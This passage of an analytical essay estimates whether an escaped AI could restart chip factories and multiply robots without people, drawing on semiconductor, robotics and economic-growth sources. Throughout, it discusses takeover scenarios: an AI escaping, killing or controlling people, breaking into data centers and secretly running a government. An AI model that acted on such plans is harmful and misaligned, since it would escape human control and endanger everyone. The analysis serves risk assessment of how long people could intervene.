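| Reaching good yields with the newest technology | 1 to 2 years |

TSMC's first factory in Arizona took about three and a half years from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production in late 2024. A Samsung engineer thinks that better planning by AI could save three to six months of construction, but concrete would still need about a month to harden, and new machines would need weeks or months of testing.

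An AI that inherited working factories could skip construction and the wait for machines. It would mainly have to get wafers through the process and raise the yield. The time needed to build and equip a factory would matter if the AI wanted more factories than people had left it.

ASML's plans suggest how fast the supply of machines can grow when customers will pay almost anything for them. In July, ASML (2026) expected capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to add 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 110 machines a year. By October, the company said even this wouldn't fully meet demand (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). At 30% a year, production takes about 2.6 years to double. The Samsung engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML reach 200 machines a year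 within two years.

### What would vanish with the workers

If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but their machines and textbooks remained, Lee thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine. The AI Impacts post similarly argues that engineers gain much of this expertise through apprenticeship and experience, and that other organizations have struggled to copy it.

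But some of what Lee describes would survive. The machines' software stores their settings, and factories keep detailed records of measurements, faults and repairs. An AI with those files could find how every machine was set on the last day, but not always why, or what to change when a machine drifted. It would also lack whatever nobody had recorded, such as how tight a fitting should feel or which warnings the night shift had learned to ignore.

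The trouble other organizations have had is only partial evidence that an AI would struggle too, because TSMC's rivals can't read its records, whereas an AI in an abandoned TSMC factory could read all of them. But when TSMC moved its methods to Arizona, it sent experienced staff from Taiwan and trained American recruits in its Taiwanese factories. Its success there shows that experienced people can bring chipmaking expertise to a new site, but not that anyone could recover that expertise from files.

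Learning by experiment would take time even for an AI that understood every file. The Samsung engineer's post explains that a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and that nobody understands these interactions well enough to simulate them. The only way to find out is to process real wafers. If each round of tests takes three months and the AI needs *n* rounds one after another, the work takes

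*n*/4 years

however fast the AI thinks. The one or two years that leading factories usually need would correspond to four to eight rounds, while twenty years would correspond to 80. A very capable AI that could read the old records should not need 80 rounds to repeat something that had worked the month before.

An estimate of decades is more plausible if the delays add up along the supply chain. The AI can't test wafers without photoresist, and it can't make photoresist until it has restarted the chemical plants that supply the ingredients. It could begin with leftover stocks and work on many links at once, but photoresist usually keeps for a year or less. The hardest link is ASML's EUV lithography machine. ASML's 2010 prototype produced one watt of EUV light, too little for volume production, and the company shipped its first machine for high-volume manufacturing in 2018. An AI with finished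 machines to take apart would have an easier task than the inventors did, but building new ones, including their mirrors and lasers, might well take it several years.

### Whether AIs would already know the work

Cotra replies to Lee that companies will have trained AIs on this tacit knowledge long before the workers are gone, because replacing scarce specialists is profitable. The companies would use reinforcement learning, in which an AI practices a task and training strengthens the behavior that worked.

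Lee wasn't sure that running a chip factory without people would be profitable, because if the factory ran no faster, its owner would save only the workers' wages. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that a shortage of trained workers keeps hindering efforts to bring chipmaking back to the United States. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but he suspected that most of the routine work was already automated and that the workers in short supply were those who knew how to fix a particular machine and would work the night shift.

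The Samsung engineer largely confirms his account. Machines in the most advanced factories already do everything except maintain and repair themselves. The engineer expects perfectly reliable humanoid robots to raise output by less than 1%, and warns that a robot could cause enormous losses by confusing two similar seals. Technicians are in short supply, but entry-level courses take only 8 to 10 weeks and a full qualification takes about two years, so the engineer thinks better training could solve the shortage.

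This makes Cotra's argument weaker for repairs than for engineering. The engineer's job includes building AI models that find the causes of defects, so at least one major chipmaker is already automating some of the thinking. It has less reason to hurry with repair robots. An AI that escaped in the next few years might therefore know a great deal about why chips fail but have almost no practice at repairs such as changing a pump. It could train new technicians in months if there were living people to direct, but if everyone were dead, it would have to teach robots the work without a human expert to correct them.

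Cotra also expects AIs to become good at learning unfamiliar jobs in general, whatever companies choose to automate. When something unexpected happened, they could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. When Collier asked about the many suppliers further up the chain, where there is less money in training an AI for each task, Cotra pointed to the same broadly trained robots that she expects to handle odd jobs. If these robots arrive within her ten years, Lee's thought experiment is much weaker. She would like someone to work out how much of TSMC's physical work machines do now and track that share over time, which would show whether such robots were taking over the work.

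### How few chips would be enough

An AI that only needed to keep running could accept yields poor enough to put a commercial chip factory out of business. An AI with 100,000 GPUs that lost 9% of them a year, the higher of the two rates from Meta's training jobs, would need 9,000 replacements a year. Roughly 60 of the largest GPUs fit on a wafer. If only one in ten worked, each wafer would yield six, and the AI would need 1,500 wafers a year, or about four a day.

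If each of the year's 1,500 wafers has to pass through an EUV machine 20 times, that makes 30,000 passes. ASML rates its current standard model at 230 wafers an hour, so a single machine could do the year's patterning in less than six days. The AI would have the rest of the year for repairs and experiments, and it could strip parts from the few hundred other EUV machines in the world. It would also avoid some of the defects that the Samsung engineer describes, because they appear only when a factory processes about 1,000 wafers a day.

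But a chip factory doesn't shrink in proportion to its output. Even for four wafers a day, the AI would need at least one working machine of every kind, a supply of every chemical, and a way to make memory and package the chips. Keeping the machines working is a large business. In the second quarter of 2026, ASML made about 30% of its sales from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already owned.

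The AI might do better to avoid EUV. TSMC made Nvidia's A100 with an older process that uses deep ultraviolet light, and the A100 does about a third as many calculations per second as the H100. The Chinese company SMIC, which can't buy EUV machines, has made chips of a similar generation. ASML expects to have the capacity this year to build about 130 of the immersion machines that such chips require, twice its capacity for EUV machines, and chip factories already have many more. Older chips use more electricity for the same work, but the AI would no longer be competing with anyone for it.

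### Whether chips would limit growth

Replacing worn-out chips is a much smaller job than making enough for a growing population of AIs and robots. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a feedback loop in which robots mine the materials, build the chip factories and run them. The new chips then train better AIs, which design better robots to build more factories.

The Samsung engineer expects this to start slowly. The post cites an industry forecast that capacity for advanced chips will grow by 14% a year. The engineer estimates that an AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise this to between 17% and 18% over the next two or three years, even with humanoid robots. Capacity would then double in a little over four years, instead of a little over five. The engineer calls the estimate a guess and relied heavily on an AI model to research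 and write the post. Building and equipping one factory also takes about as long as the period the estimate covers, so anything that AIs started today would barely show up in the figures.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has calculated that a fully automated economy could double about once a year. A reader of the first post in his series suggested that the main obstacle might be doubling leading-edge chip production that often. Binder replied that chipmaking is only a small part of the machinery and buildings such an economy needs, and that the economy could make up for long delivery times by making more at once. The reader doubted that money could expand such a complicated industry so quickly, and thought chips might become the limit by the fourth doubling if not the first, but didn't expect them to prevent fairly rapid growth.

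Binder is right that a delay doesn't by itself limit growth. If demand doubles every year and a machine takes *L* years to deliver, manufacturers have to start

2ᴸ

times as many machines today as their customers need today. For a delivery time of 18 months, that is 2.8 times as many. But somebody has to be able to start them, and ASML's planned 30% a year is far too slow. The small size of the industry doesn't help much either if nothing else can do its job. *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth* counts specialized hardware as a real obstacle to shifting resources quickly, and it is hard to imagine a car factory switching to EUV mirrors.

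Binder is skeptical that chips would be a bottleneck, but he says he hasn't investigated this in detail and that his model could miss a bottleneck that falls within a larger sector. He also assumes that an AI worker needs about as much computing as a human brain. He accepts that growth could be much slower if it needed a thousand times more, though he expects the cost of running AIs to keep falling.

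Another reader asked whether the problem was chips in general or only leading-edge ones. EUV production may be hard to expand quickly, but factories for older chips may be much easier to build in large numbers. This seems to be the best answer to the bottleneck argument, because a robot's motor controllers and sensors don't need the newest chips and, judging by the A100, its AI might not either.

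An AI would also start with a large stock of chips. Epoch AI estimated that just four companies had the equivalent of more than two million H100s. If each H100 equivalent could control ten robots (an invented figure), they could run 20 million robots before anyone made another chip. More efficient software would let the same chips do more. The Samsung engineer, who is otherwise very doubtful about fast growth, leaves open whether better algorithms could make the limits on manufacturing largely irrelevant.

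### When chipmaking would affect the window

People who discovered an escaped AI could probably stop advanced chip production quickly, because there are few leading factories and their locations are well known. But the AI could run on its existing chips for years, so closing the factories would mainly keep it from growing while people looked for it.

If the AI had already gained power over people, it could keep the chipmakers at their jobs and wouldn't need to restart anything. If it had killed everyone, people's chance to stop it would have ended before the restart began. In both cases, the difficulty of chipmaking affects what the AI can do after it has won. That difficulty could still give people more time beforehand if it made the AI delay killing the factory workers.

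If the AI escaped with few chips and couldn't win without many more, chip production would determine how long people had to stop it. Suppose it had 100,000 GPUs and needed two million to match the AIs that people still trusted. If its stock grew by 18% a year, the top of the Samsung engineer's range, catching up would take about 18 years, even if people added no chips of their own. It could catch up much faster by breaking into existing data centers.

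## How many robots exist and how fast factories could make more

An escaped AI could get more chips by breaking into data centers, but it couldn't get maintenance workers that way. Few existing robots can do maintenance, so factories would have to build better ones.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how quickly factories could make more robots. They counted the robots made worldwide in 2025, measured how fast output had grown since 2022, and looked at how fast other industries had grown in wartime. They also worked out which factories and parts would run short as production grew.

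| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, factories would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust that projection, because doubling is easier when a company starts from a few hundred robots, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable, because companies buy them for inspection and security work.

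The humanoid trend has continued so far. Nearly 25,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher IDC in Gasgoo's *IDC: AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). That is more than five times as many as a year earlier, which means shipments doubled about every five months. Other counts differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists totals from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 from China alone, and *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) quotes an even higher figure from a Chinese industry official.

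Many of these robots still do little physical work. AgiBot, the largest seller, has more than 300 robots performing and giving tours at a theme park and 100 guiding shoppers in ASDA stores, though its wheeled model also tests tablets in a factory. IDC expects shipments to pass 750,000 a year by 2030. If shipments in 2026 are near 50,000, they would have to double about once a year to reach that level, which is half the recent rate.

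### Factories and gears

A new robot factory takes at least 6 to 9 months to build in China, even with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Western companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes 6 to 10 months.

Denain and Rivière used RoboFab, an American humanoid factory, to estimate how much factory space mass production would need. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, equal to 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building that much space would take about 40,000 workers, and running it would take another 40,000 to 120,000. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) describes a newer Chinese plant, which UBTECH opened in September. It covers 14,000 square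 meters (about 150,000 square feet) and has a planned capacity of over 10,000 robots a year. At that output per square foot, making 10 million a year would take about 150 million square feet. Both calculations rest on the companies' targets, and RoboFab was making only 150 to 500 robots a year.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears in a robot's joints. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades some of the speed for force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about 3 million of one type, the planetary reducer, each year, and a fairly simple humanoid needs six:

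3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

A second type of reducer sets the same limit, about 30 times the 2025 output of humanoids if no other industry gets any of these reducers. Torque sensors and precise position sensors would run short next, at about 1.25 million humanoids a year. Cameras, batteries and bearings wouldn't limit production.

Reducers are much easier to make than chips because they require precision in micrometers instead of nanometers and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to quadruple by 2030 even without a rush, and think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible with one. Some of the extra reducers would go into better hands rather than more robots. Tesla's latest humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied it, each robot might need three times as many reducers.

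### How much urgency helps

War gives some idea of how fast factories can expand when customers will take everything they make.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 1.4 |
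| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 |
| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.2 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 times | 4.65 times | 4.7 |

Denain and Rivière use speedups of 1.4 to 2.2, from the cases they consider most comparable. If output grows by a factor of *g* each year, it doubles every

12/log₂(*g*) months

Output of four-legged robots now grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives a factor of 3.2 to 5.1, at which output would double every five to seven months. This is close to the source's estimate of five to eight months. Output of robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots might double every 10 to 16 months.

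Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, expects far slower growth. He argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026) that hardware takes decades to spread. In 1987 he first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a freeway, and Waymo is now licensed for only about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. He has also noted that launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years, which he considers very fast for a complex technology. At that rate, output doubles about every 26 months.

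Much of the delay in Brooks's driving example came before the cars worked well enough to sell. The wartime factories were mostly making things that already worked, so they are a better guide to how fast factories could make robots after someone had built a useful one, but not to how long it would take to build the first.

### A rush that starts at the end of 2027

In Denain and Rivière's scenario, robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. If production then grew at wartime rates, it would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. But companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, and reducers would stay scarce for a year or two. After allowing for both delays, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to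 go unusually well.

Those are yearly rates at the end of 2030, not the number of robots in existence. If output stayed at 200,000 a year through 2028 and then grew steadily for two years, factories would have made a total of about 2 million humanoids in the "clearly achievable" case and 3 to 5 million in the plausible one, and some of those would already have broken. Even 5 million is a twentieth of the 100 million that Lee has in mind.

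The scenario assumes that human engineers, managers and factory workers run everything. It leaves out any help from a superintelligence, as well as robots building robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves. It therefore describes what people might build for an escaped AI if they didn't know about it or if it already controlled them. If they knew and were free to refuse, they could stop production by closing a fairly small number of factories.

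An AI that escaped today would find tens of thousands of humanoid robots. If it escaped three years into such a rush to build more, it would find millions, and those robots would be much more useful.

### What current robots can do

The rush begins only when robots can do most manual work, and today's can't. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports a test by the company Figure in 30 homes that were new to its humanoids. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and completed the whole task in 56% of trials. With a model trained without Figure's data on human behavior, the rate was 9%. The difference gives some support to Cotra's view that control limits robots more than their bodies do. Even so, a 56% completion rate would be too low for work such as repairing pumps.

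Customers are still cautious. GXO, a logistics company, plans to use up to 1,000 humanoid robots in its warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

Humanoid robots' endurance is improving, at least for walking. In October, Figure announced that one of its robots had walked on a treadmill for nine days, taking 1.2 million steps. Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026) adds that a cable supplied its power. On batteries, humanoids last from about 90 minutes to five hours, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (2026). An AI could get around the battery limit with cables or spare batteries. Parts that wear out are a bigger problem, and walking on a treadmill doesn't test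 the hands.

Peng (2026), in *人形机器人的寿命短板* (roughly, "The lifespan problem of humanoid robots"), interviewed companies that had used robots in factories and warehouses. One said that hands from Inspire Robots, a leading supplier, broke after about 50 lifts of a five-kilogram load. Inspire called this an isolated case and said its hands had lasted up to a million cycles in tests under load. An engineer at Geek+, which makes warehouse robots, said leading companies' hands last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps. A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so it would wear out such a hand in one to two months.

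At that pace, a million robots would need 6 to 12 million new hands a year. Inspire shipped a little over 10,000 last year. Repairing a power plant takes far fewer grasps than moving boxes all day, so an AI's robots might need many fewer replacements, but the AI would still have to make or stockpile them.

Simpler machines last much longer. The Geek+ engineer said two-finger grippers have essentially no lifespan problem, although they can't pick up everything in a large warehouse. In January 2026, Brooks reported that one of his former company's Sawyer robots had just shut down in an Oregon factory after 35,236 hours, or about four years of nonstop operation.

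### Whether robots need human hands

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks argues that companies are training their robots on the wrong data. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, but the companies rely largely on videos of people working, which don't record what the hands feel. AI learned to recognize speech and images partly because engineers already had good ways to record and process sound and pictures, and nobody has an equivalent for touch. Brooks expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

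Capable robot hands may be closer than he suggests. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* describes a commercial hand that has about 1,000 touch sensors per fingertip and moves almost as freely as a human hand. It costs more than $50,000, and such hands are still weaker and less durable than human ones. The post predicts good hands for a few thousand dollars within five years. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, is less optimistic and says nobody has made such tiny touch sensors survive heavy use. Chinese competition has lowered prices, but Wang (2026), in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof*, reports that makers have not yet shown that hands with several fingers can do factory work reliably.

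In a conversation with Lee, Cotra asked whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million, or whether engineers don't know how. The newest hands suggest that engineers know how to make one sensitive and flexible, but not yet how to make it tough as well. Collier, who interviewed them, mentioned that robots might combine pressure sensors with infrared ones, much as driverless cars use radar and lasers to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

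Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, thinks that robots don't need humanlike hands, because simple machines can do skilled work if something competent controls them. People have handled radioactive material with remotely operated arms since the late 1940s, and have used similar machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. An AI could also redesign jobs so that they don't require fingers, for example by attaching tools directly to a robot's arm.

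One of Brooks's own examples supports Binder. In a video from a Swedish laboratory, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles and takes four times as long, but still lights the match. An AI could make up for such slowness in robots by using more of them, just as it could if they often broke down.

But the woman could still feel the rest of her hand, and she had handled small objects all her life. Amputees and remote operators also use human brains to control their hardware. Binder's examples therefore show that simple hardware is enough for a lot of skilled work, but they don't show when AI will control it as well as people do. Two-finger grippers would also still be awkward for some jobs, such as turning an object around in the hand or holding something long and thin.

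Brooks may well be right that humanoids won't match people at every manual job for a decade or more, but an escaped AI could manage with much less capable robots if it chose its own equipment and had time to work slowly. Durability would matter more than dexterity, because a clumsy robot can retry a task as long as it doesn't break down.

### Which existing robots an AI could use

About 99% of the robots that factories produced in 2025 were wheeled robots and drones, which would be little help with maintenance. A robot vacuum cleaner has no arm. A drone can inspect a power line or attack someone, but it has nothing to brace itself against while it loosens a stuck bolt. Four-legged robots can carry cameras around a power plant, but most can't fix the problems they find.

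That leaves about 1%, nearly all of them robotic arms. If arms last about ten years, Denain and Rivière's figures imply that around 4 million are in use. The arms are strong and precise, but factories bolt them to the floor and equip them for particular jobs. Before an arm could repair a cooling pump, people or other robots would have to move it and fit new tools.

Humanoid robots can walk to the equipment they would maintain. Counts suggest there were roughly 40,000 to 60,000 of them by mid-2026. Unitree alone had made about 18,000 by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026), but by June more than 11,000 of its robots were G1s, a child-sized model. An AI that escaped now could therefore plausibly use about 1% of the world's robots for maintenance if it had help moving the robot arms, and fewer than one in a thousand if it didn't.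 It would also have to move the humanoids from laboratories, shops and theme parks to power plants.

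## How fast a fully automated industry could double

People make nearly all of today's robots. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) calls this direct growth and distinguishes it from replicative growth, in which robots make robots. Direct growth stops if people refuse to take part, but replicative growth could continue without them, and each new robot would help build more. If production kept speeding up this way, the result would be an industrial explosion. An AI that began with too few robots would need people until its robots and factories had multiplied enough.

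### More output from the same workers

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar sketch how this might go in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect it to begin with an AI directing human workers through devices they carry, as in *AI 2027*. The AI would show each worker how to do the job better and coordinate thousands of them on a single project. This needs no robots, so it could start as soon as AIs were clever enough.

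Davidson and Hadshar guess that AI-directed human labor could raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and the best firms produce about three times as much as the average firm. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could roughly double the manual workforce. Together these give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they round to 10.

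That is probably too high. Some firms are better than others because they employ better workers, so the first two factors may partly overlap. More workers also need more machines. A factory that runs one shift a day could add two more, but one that already runs day and night has no free machines for extra workers. Still, even a threefold gain would help an AI that had taken power over people, because it could have them build the first robot factories. The gain comes only once, however, so the AI would need robots to keep growing.

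### Two estimates of about a year

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how fast robots and factories could double. Both methods assume that AIs can control robots as well as people control their bodies, and that the robots and machines themselves are no better than today's.

The first compares what factories make with what they are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note misprints trillions as billions). If they had made nothing but more buildings and equipment, replacing all of it would have taken

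5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this doubling time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less. They expect the savings from running factories day and night to outweigh the cost of labor, which the calculation leaves out.

The second estimate is based on how soon a robot could earn enough to buy another robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock would work three times as many hours, and if an AI directed it as well as the best workers direct themselves, it might get twice as much done in each hour. It would then earn $240,000 a year. A robot would cost about $100,000 to buy, so it could pay for another in five months.

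Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short. The $100,000 price includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because the manufacturer spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of robots. If the factories had to double every year, the price of each year's robots would have to cover a complete new set of factories, and that part of the price would rise tenfold. Building factories in weeks instead of a year or two would raise the cost further. These corrections raise the estimate to one or two years. If AI did the design and management for free, that might then halve the estimate.

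One method starts with a doubling time of two years and the other with five months. Both reach a year through corrections that are mostly guesses, so they agree less closely than they seem to. Davidson and Hadshar put the doubling time at around a year in their main text, but at "a few years" near the end of the appendix. For comparison, the world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

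Each method also has its own gap. A robot earns $240,000 a year only while someone will pay that much for its work, and millions of competing robots would push the price down. Comparing factories with their output leaves out suppliers. A robot factory can't keep doubling its production unless steel mills, mines and power plants grow too, and power plants need a lot of equipment for each dollar of electricity they sell.

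### Counting the whole supply chain

Damon Binder included the suppliers. The simplest version of his method treats the economy as a stock of identical machines that make more machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review economists' models of this kind. If a machine can build *a* machines a year, the economy reinvests a share *s* of what it makes, and a share *d* of the machines wears out each year, the stock grows at a rate of

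*g* = *s* × *a* − *d*

and doubles every

ln 2 / *g* years

where ln 2 is about 0.693. Suppose each machine can build one more a year and a tenth of them wear out. If the economy reinvests everything, *g* is 0.9 and the stock doubles in about nine months. If it reinvests half, *g* is 0.4 and doubling takes 21 months.

A real economy has many kinds of machine, and none of them can copy itself alone. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses input-output tables to deal with this. The US government surveys businesses about what they buy and from whom, and the tables record, for example, how much aluminum goes into a dollar's worth of aircraft and how much electricity goes into the aluminum. Binder adds figures for the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. He then requires that, in each of 398 industries,

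output = materials used up + replacements for worn-out equipment + new equipment

If **x** is the list of every industry's output, this becomes

**x** = *M***x** + *R***x** + *gC***x**

*M* records the materials each industry uses per dollar of output, *R* records the replacements it needs each year, and *C* records the equipment it must own. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest growth rate, *g*, that every industry can sustain at once. Only one mix of industries grows that fast. Too few steel mills would leave machine makers short of steel, and too many would produce steel that goes to waste.

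Binder's central figure for *g*, with factories running around the clock as in wartime, is 0.788 a year. At that rate, the economy would double in 0.693 ÷ 0.788 = 0.88 years, or about 10.6 months. He assumes that robots and AIs can do every job, that a robot body costs $30,000, and that nobody invents anything else. He gets similar results for other rich countries.

Several things would slow this down. Each row of the table keeps the costs from the rows above it.

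| What Binder includes | Growth rate a year, wartime hours | Doubling time, wartime hours | Doubling time if factories never stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.85 | 10 months | 6 months |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months | 7 months |
| Poorer ores and costlier energy | 0.70 | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 months | 9 months |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 26 months | 15 months |

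Construction delays slow growth less than their length suggests, because builders don't buy everything on the first day. If a factory takes a year to build, the average beam or machine waits about six months before it is useful. With no other delays, even an average wait of two years for buildings would lower Binder's central growth rate only to 0.49 per year, for a doubling time of 17 months.

In Binder's table, making robots and chips ten times as expensive lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 per year and lengthens the doubling time from under 11 months to 18. That is a larger effect than he suggests in his AI Frontiers article, which says the growth rate wouldn't change significantly. Higher robot costs matter because today's robots are fragile, and an AI that had to keep replacing their hands would spend much more on each robot than the $30,000 price of its body.

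Fuel could also run short. Binder calculates that building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the world's oil. An economy that ran on nuclear power or on solar panels and batteries would take about 17 or 18 months to double, not counting delays. Coal would last far longer. Binder objects to burning it mainly because of the damage to the climate, but a hostile AI might not share that objection.

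Binder later estimated that the economy could double every four to eight months if it changed how it made things. It wouldn't need offices or driver's cabs, and it could build cheap machines that wore out quickly, since a machine that lasts thirty years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. It could also return to older methods, some from 1947, that used more workers and less equipment.

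These estimates are less certain, partly because nobody has run a modern economy this way. Delays also matter more as growth speeds up. If each machine can build two others a year and never wears out, the number of machines doubles in about four months, provided new ones start work at once. A six-month wait before each new machine starts work raises the doubling time to more than seven months.

Most economists expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth. Binder argues, plausibly, that this amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen. Trammell and Korinek also find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could make more machines without workers, even if AI did no research. The dispute is mostly about when robots will be able to do every job, which can't be determined from input-output tables.

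### Starting from today's economy

Even if AI could do all the work in the United States, the economy couldn't immediately start doubling every year, because it makes plenty of consumer goods and services but too little of the equipment that makes other equipment. Machinery is now about 1% of American output. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, it would be 17%, and the share of basic metals would be eleven times as large as it is today.

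In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how quickly a planner could shift production while holding people's living standards constant. Machinery and metals could double within months. Electricity would be the slowest of the important industries, because it is already large and needs so much equipment. Energy production would double in 2.4 years if factories ran around the clock and construction had no delays, or in about four years with realistic delays. The next doubling would take about two years, because by then the economy would have most of the industries it needed.

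These times change fairly little when Binder varies his assumptions. If the economy reinvests at most half its output and new equipment takes half a year to come into use, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. If it reinvests 30% and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes nearly seven years. Scrapping existing buildings and machines for parts saves a few months at most, because people are still using most of them and much of the rest is housing.

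Robots would multiply much faster than the economy as a whole, because they are a small part of it and the rest can easily supply their parts. Binder calculates that there would be more than 20 million robots around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. Most of this early growth is direct growth, even if robots do the work, because industries that people built are making the first robots. Binder's calculation leaves out any wait for the first robot factories and for investors to start moving their money.

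He assumes full automation from the first day, so his four years begin when AIs and robots can do everything. An AI that escapes before then also has to wait for that day. If it escapes later, companies may already have made much of the change.

### From 200,000 robots to 20 million

The number of doublings matters as much as the speed of each. Suppose an AI has 200,000 capable robots and needs 20 million. Growing the stock a hundredfold takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings. That is about 13 years if the stock doubles every two years, 6.6 years if it doubles every year, and 3.3 years if it doubles every six months.

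Nobody knows how many robots would be enough. In their conversation, Cotra guessed millions, while Lee thought running a whole society on an AI's instructions would take tens of millions of people. The table gives the number of doublings needed for different starting stocks and requirements.

| Capable robots at the start | 1 million needed | 20 million needed | 100 million needed |
|---|---|---|---|
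| 20,000 | 5.6 | 10 | 12.3 |
| 200,000 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 9 |
| 2 million | none | 3.3 | 5.6 |

At one doubling a year, these are also the times in years. Cutting the requirement from 20 million robots to one million saves more than four years, and so does starting with 20 times as many robots. *When will androids outnumber humans?* starts from a target date instead, and calculates that humanoid robots would have to increase by 73.5% a year, doubling every 15 months for 25 years, to match the human population by 2050.

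The doublings may also get shorter. Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it, and if robots cost half as much to make, the same industry can make them twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot stock, based on the record of other industries. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of the stock, and the first of those took a year, going from 200,000 robots to 20 million would take about 4.7 years, compared with 6.6 if every doubling took a year.

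At the fast end of their range, it would take only two years, but the sixth doubling would have to happen in eleven days. No one can build an ordinary factory that quickly, so the fast end doesn't seem possible for conventional robots. The slow end may also be too optimistic. Some of the chemical, energy and farming products in their sources needed as many as ten doublings before their cost halved, and at that rate the AI would gain almost nothing before it reached 20 million.

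### An AI without the whole economy behind it

The short doubling times depend on a lot of cooperation. Binder imagines a planner who directs every industry, and in his AI Frontiers article he expects investors to invest heavily in robots. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that robots could multiply faster than they paid for themselves, because outside investors would cover the difference.

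An AI that people still trusted would get this help without asking. One that had secretly taken over a government might come even closer to Binder's planner, since it could order companies to make machine tools instead of cars. His model therefore fits an AI whose escape no one has noticed, or one already in power, much better than one people are trying to shut down.

Binder also has a simpler calculation that suits an AI with few resources. Suppose that investors put a share *f* of the country's yearly output into a separate industry that runs without people and reinvests everything it makes. If *k* is the amount of equipment needed for each dollar of yearly output, this industry becomes as large as the existing economy after

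(1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gk*/*f*) years

If investors initially put in 13% of American output, about as much as the country now spends on buildings and equipment, that takes around five years. With 0.1%, it takes around twelve. The difference is only seven years because the industry grows mostly by reinvesting.

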